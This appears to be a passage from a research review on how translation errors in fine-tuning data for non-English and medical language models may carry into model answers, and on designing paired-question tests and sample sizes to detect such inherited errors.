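If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the form of its answers, translation errors should do little harm. Chen and colleagues attribute this view of fine-tuning, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, and also cite research that found fine-tuning at its current scale can't add knowledge. On this view, a model trained on a record with a wrong dose would learn to state a dose in one clear sentence but would take the number from its earlier training.

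Several results fit this view. The source of the data hardly affected MMLU or maths scores, and Paul and colleagues' Hindi models did about as well with the poorer translations left in as with them removed. In the Arabic study, the 8B base model improved slightly more on the Arabic MMLU questions after training on English alone (42.4) than on Arabic alone (40.4), so the gain didn't depend on the translated text.

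But the round-trip experiment counts against a strict version of the hypothesis. Round-trip data and data translated from English both contain the faults of machine translation, and both teach a model to answer questions in Chinese. Yet every model did better on Chinese exams with content that came from Chinese speakers, which would be odd if only format mattered. Other results also count against it. In the Arabic study, the 70B base model scored 67.3 on MMLU with Arabic data and 61.9 with English data. Liu and colleagues found that their repaired, localised data raised accuracy on questions about everyday Korean culture from 18.5% to 24.2%. In the experiments with deliberately bad medical advice, fine-tuned models gave dangerous answers to new questions, although their earlier training must have included plenty of sound medicine.

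Even where the hypothesis holds, it implies more protection from drift in some cases than in others. It depends on the model having already learned the right answer, which is more plausible for a common drug in English than for a medical term in Tetun. Some kinds of drift are also arguably part of the format. If the training answers always have "will" where the English had "may", a model could retain what it learned about a drug and still learn to sound too certain. Zhu and colleagues' translation model picked up a word-by-word style from as few as 32 examples, so a model may not need much data to learn such a habit.

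The hypothesis plausibly explains why average scores change so little, but it doesn't justify leaving a known dosing error in a dataset.

### Tracing an error from a record to an answer

The table sets out what each group measured about its translations and, separately, about its models.

| Study | Measured about the translations | Measured about the models |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No error counts; the round trip gives a rough total cost of defects | Exams, maths and written answers |
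| Paul and colleagues | Five quality scores from a language model | Maths, instructions and written answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Corrections sorted into translation, content and local adaptation | Reviewers' preferences and cultural knowledge |
| Pieri and colleagues | One score out of 100, with some expert review | Medical exams |
| Saadi and colleagues | Translators compared by hand and by exam score | Medical exams |
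| Yang and colleagues | Experts' ratings for accuracy, fluency and completeness | Medical exams and links between statements |
| de Jesus and Nunes | Experts' ratings for accuracy and fluency | A medical exam |

None of these groups appears to have counted lost negations, changed hedges, wrong units, wrong doses or altered conditions in its training data and then looked for them in the model's answers. Such a study may exist but doesn't seem to be well known. The gap is understandable because most of these researchers wanted to know whether translated data is useful, which an exam score is enough to show.

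The Tetun project has already released its bilingual records and fine-tuned models, which are most of what such a study needs. An unexpected spelling in one published record could serve as a harmless tracer. The record translates "atrophic vaginitis" as "vajanite atrófika" in both the question and the answer, although the Portuguese "vaginite" suggests the spelling "vajinite". If the fine-tuned model writes "vajanite" and the original model doesn't, the spelling very probably came from the translated data.

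## How to test a model for inherited translation errors

A developer who translates the test questions with the same system as the training data may put the same mistake in both, and the model then earns a mark for repeating it. Suppose that a translator always turns "antibiotics" into "insecticide", and that an exam asks what a patient with bacterial pneumonia needs. The mark depends on where the error is:

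| Error in the training data | Error in the answer key | Model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Antibiotics | Right |
| Yes | No | Insecticide | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Antibiotics | Wrong, though the answer is sound |
| Yes | Yes | Insecticide | Right, though the answer is dangerous |

A test can reveal an inherited translation error only if its answer key is correct. If the error is only in the key, a model without the error will score lower than it should.

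### Training and test data from the same translator

There is some direct evidence that a model scores higher when the same system translated its training and test data. Oh, Ko and Yun (2022), in *Synergy with Translation Artifacts for Training and Inference in Multilingual Tasks*, trained an older language model to classify product reviews. They trained one version on original reviews in several languages and another on the same reviews after a system had translated them into English and back. Training on the round-trip translations lowered average accuracy from 62.0% to 60.4% on original test reviews, but raised it from 56.2% to 56.8% on test reviews that the same system had translated into English.

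The gain is small, and it probably comes from the translator's general style, since a review's rating seldom depends on one mistranslated word, though a medical answer often does. Translation can also change a test's difficulty without introducing an outright error. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) found in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* that translating two related statements separately reduces the number of words they share, which models rely on heavily to judge whether one statement follows from the other.

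In GlobMed, a current medical example, Yang and colleagues used the same translation process for the training and test data. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 42.0% to 57.3% for MedGemma-4B and from 43.8% to 62.2% for Qwen3-4B, but the researchers say they can't completely rule out bias from translation. Shared translations can't explain the whole gain, because the models also improved in English, the original language of most of the questions. Testing the models on questions from a different translator would show how much of the rest of the gain depends on the shared translation process. Outside researchers can't run that test, because restrictions on part of the training data prevent the developers from releasing the models.

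### What translation errors do to test scores

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (May 2026) has the most detailed figures on errors in the tests themselves. The researchers studied five English benchmarks that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. The benchmarks cover exam questions, school maths, sentence completion and common misconceptions. Professional linguists marked the errors in 225 items, 25 in each of nine languages, and found about six per item, including minor style faults.

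Some of the errors change what the question asks:

- In a French medical question, a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts becomes a female patient. Breast growth is a symptom in a boy but ordinary puberty in a girl.
- In a Slovenian history question, "without resolve" becomes "with decision".
- In the Danish law question about a 200-acre tract, the acres later become hectares.
- In a Danish maths problem, 2 miles becomes 3 km. That is reasonable rounding, but the answer key still assumes 2 miles.

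The researchers then asked four language models to mark the errors, and compared them with xCOMET-XXL, a quality estimation system. GPT-5.2's marks matched the linguists' most closely, with an F1 of 0.55, and it found 44% of the passages they had marked. xCOMET-XXL scored 0.28, and the other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. GPT-5.2's agreement with the linguists ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian.

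To estimate how much the errors matter, the researchers took 651 translated items from three of the benchmarks and collected answers from eight models. They fitted this equation:

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma\left(\beta_T T + \beta_S S + \beta_{EN}\, y^{EN} + C\right)$$

Here y is 1 if the model answers the translated item correctly, and y^EN is 1 if it answers the English original correctly. T is 1 if the translation has an error, and S is 1 if the English original has a fault. C adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model, and σ converts the total into a probability.

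Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on items with a translation error, depending on which language model had marked the errors. Among items that a model had solved in English, the difference was 6 to 11 points. By GPT-5.2's marks, 63% of the answers were to items with an error, and an error went with a drop of 6.76 points, so the overall loss is roughly

$$0.63 \times 6.76 \approx 4.3 \text{ points}$$

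This is a correlation, and sentences that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer. T also treats a stiff phrase and a reversed meaning alike, so the average probably understates the effect of a serious error.

The researchers also predicted how the eight models would have scored without translation errors, and the models' ranking hardly changed. That result largely follows from the method, because the equation has one β_T for all the models and so assumes that an error harms each of them to a similar degree. It can't show whether a model trained on DeepL translations has an advantage on a DeepL test.

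### Errors in maths, MMLU and medical tests

Human translation doesn't guarantee an error-free test. MGSM consists of 250 English maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) that the German version of one problem left out a "not". It asks how many girls are in the girl scouts instead of how many are not, so a model that reads the German correctly gets no credit.

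GPT-5 at first scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English, partly because the marking program misread numbers in the French format. Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions raised it by another 8.4. The English score rose by 2 points, leaving a final gap of 1.2 points. A test of doses in a language with decimal commas would need the same checks on its marking program and questions.

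Peter and colleagues looked for faulty translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong. This method misses errors that models can work around. In one German problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models still solved it, and the researchers noticed the mistake only by reading the text. The method would also miss an error that the models share with the answer key.

Translations of MMLU have similar problems. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) reports that people corrected only about 20% of Global-MMLU, a version in 42 languages made with Google Translate. The questions and answer options were translated separately, which caused grammatical mismatches. In some languages, an adjective's gender ending can reveal the right option. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that the supposedly human-translated Hindi in another version,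 MMMLU, read like old machine translation. In its blind comparison of 50 items, Hindi speakers gave 45% of their votes to a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38% to an edited version of the existing text. Errors in the English can also carry over into translations, so *MMLU-ProX* (2025) corrected the source text before translating it.

*HealMed* (2026) compares raw machine translations of medical questions with versions that two medical experts had revised. It has 1,000 examples in each of nine languages, and most of the translations come from GlobMed. The experts rated the raw translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Revision still shifted 14 models' scores on questions with fixed answers by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu.

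Those averages ignore direction, so a rise of 5 points for one model and a fall of 5 for another give an average change of 5. Each dataset had only about 100 questions per language, so five answers that changed by chance would move a score by 5 points. The experts had changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu, so it is doubtful that their corrections caused the whole shift. On open questions, where a language model marked the answers, scores were higher on the raw versions in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The researchers suspect that the marking model is closer to the literal wording of machine translation.

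Translated tests can still be good for ranking models. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models on DeepL's version of MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Translated MMLU and a set of Swedish exams, which includes licensing exams for doctors and pharmacists, put roughly 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order. Translated MMLU and questions about Swedish people and events agreed on about three in four pairs. But a ranking depends on hundreds of answers, so it may not reveal an inherited error that affects only one of them.

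### Pairs of questions that differ in one detail

A test for inherited errors should therefore use questions that native-speaking clinicians write in the target language, without translating. Each pair should differ only in a negation, hedge, unit or condition, and the change should alter the right answer. These invented examples are in English for convenience:

| Kind of drift | First question | Change in the second | Right answers |
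|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Which painkiller should a patient on warfarin take, paracetamol or ibuprofen? | "take" becomes "not take" | Paracetamol; ibuprofen |
| Hedge | A scan report says "possible fracture". Has the radiologist confirmed a fracture? | "possible" disappears | No; yes |
| Unit | The limit for a medicine is 20 mg a day. Is 15 mg within the limit? | "15 mg" becomes "15 g" | Yes; no |
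| Condition | A leaflet says to take a second tablet only if the fever returns. It hasn't returned. Should the patient take one? | "only if" becomes "unless" | No; yes |

A model gets a pair right only if it answers both questions correctly. Otherwise a model that ignores the "not" would still get half marks.

The last three examples contain all the information the model needs, so they test whether it still accounts for small words and units. To find out whether it has learned a false fact, the clinicians also need questions it must answer from memory. For instance, if a training record changed "5 pounds" to "5 kilograms", they could ask how much weight a patient with heart failure can gain before calling the doctor. An answer of 5 kilograms would be much stronger evidence that the error came from that record than some other wrong figure would be.

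The questions have to target records whose meaning changed in translation. If translation damaged 1% of the records, 800 questions about randomly chosen records would cover only about eight damaged ones. The clinicians should write from the English record without seeing the faulty translation, which could influence their wording. They should also write comparison questions about accurately translated records, because a model that inherited the errors should make more mistakes on the damaged records than on the others.

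Clinicians should mark the open-ended answers too, without knowing which model wrote them. In *HealMed*, a language model's scores agreed fairly well with doctors' scores for Thai answers, with a concordance of 0.77 out of 1, but the concordance for Japanese answers was only 0.11. The researcher should also sample several answers to each question at the decoding settings users will get, since greedy decoding can hide an error.

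### Four models to compare

The researcher needs the base model and three fine-tuned versions of it: one trained on the raw translations, one on the same records with the drift corrected, and one on native data. All three should be trained with the same settings on datasets of the same size.

The base model is necessary because models often fail on negation anyway, and without a comparison a researcher could easily blame translation for those failures. Yoon and colleagues asked models English questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then inserted a "not". Among the questions each model had first answered correctly, Llama 3.1 8B repeated its answer in 71% of the negated versions, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40% and Gemma 3 27B in 37%.

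Models also repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues propose that a negation weakens the original answer and strengthens some alternative, but may not do so enough to overcome a strong original. Fine-tuning on medical answers could therefore make negation failures more common by raising the model's confidence, even if every translation were perfect. The model trained on corrected translations would show the same increase, so comparing it with the model trained on raw translations separates this effect from inherited errors.

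The table gives some possible results, with invented shares of wrong pairs.

| Base | Raw translations | Corrected translations | Native data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2% | 2% | The model inherited translation errors |
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% | Something else about translated data, such as its style or choice of subjects |
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% | Fine-tuning in general |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | The model already had the fault |

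Testers can distinguish between the first two rows only if editors fix translation errors and nothing else. If editors also improve the style or add local detail, as they did in Liu and colleagues' repaired data, the corrected version may do better for those reasons. Some changes to terminology aren't corrections either. A Thai clinician who advised the *HealMed* team explained that doctors in Thailand keep many English terms because no standard Thai ones exist.

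Native data will be the hardest to obtain in languages such as Tetun. A study without it could still detect inherited errors by comparing the raw and corrected versions, but it couldn't distinguish between the second and third rows.

### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose that the model trained on corrected translations gets 2% of pairs wrong and the one trained on raw translations gets 4% wrong. Both models answer the same pairs, so only pairs on which they differ help to tell them apart. Write b for the share that only the raw-trained model gets wrong, and c for the share that only the corrected-trained model gets wrong. Then b − c is 2 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is approximately

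$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

The answer depends on how far the two models make the same mistakes:

| The raw-trained model's mistakes | b | c | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include all of the other model's | 2% | 0% | About 390 |
| Include half of the other model's | 3% | 1% | About 780 |
| Are unrelated to the other model's | 3.92% | 1.92% | About 1,140 |

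About 800 pairs would be a reasonable target, since the models start from the same base and share most of their training data. Clinicians would need about 133 hours to write them, at ten minutes a pair. Reporting separate results for negations, hedges, units and conditions would require about 800 pairs of each kind, or 3,200 in all.

The test would need far more pairs if the models often failed anyway. Detecting a rise from 40% to 42% would take about 9,500 pairs if the models' mistakes were unrelated. The clinicians should therefore test their questions on the base model first and drop the kinds it usually gets wrong. Larger effects need fewer pairs. About 140 would be enough if the error rate rose from 2% to 10%, as it might when the same mistranslation occurs in many records.

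The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but several pairs about the same mistranslated term will tend to go right or wrong together. With m pairs per term and a correlation of ρ between their results, the researcher should multiply the number of pairs by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With five pairs per term and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, which raises the number of pairs required from 800 to 2,400. Covering more terms with one or two pairs each would require fewer pairs in total.

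Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, warn that a test with too few items can make machine translation seem as good as human translation when it isn't. A test for inherited errors could also be too small to detect a real difference. With 325 pairs, the same as the number of questions in the Tetun exam, a researcher would miss a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% about two times in three if the models' mistakes were unrelated.
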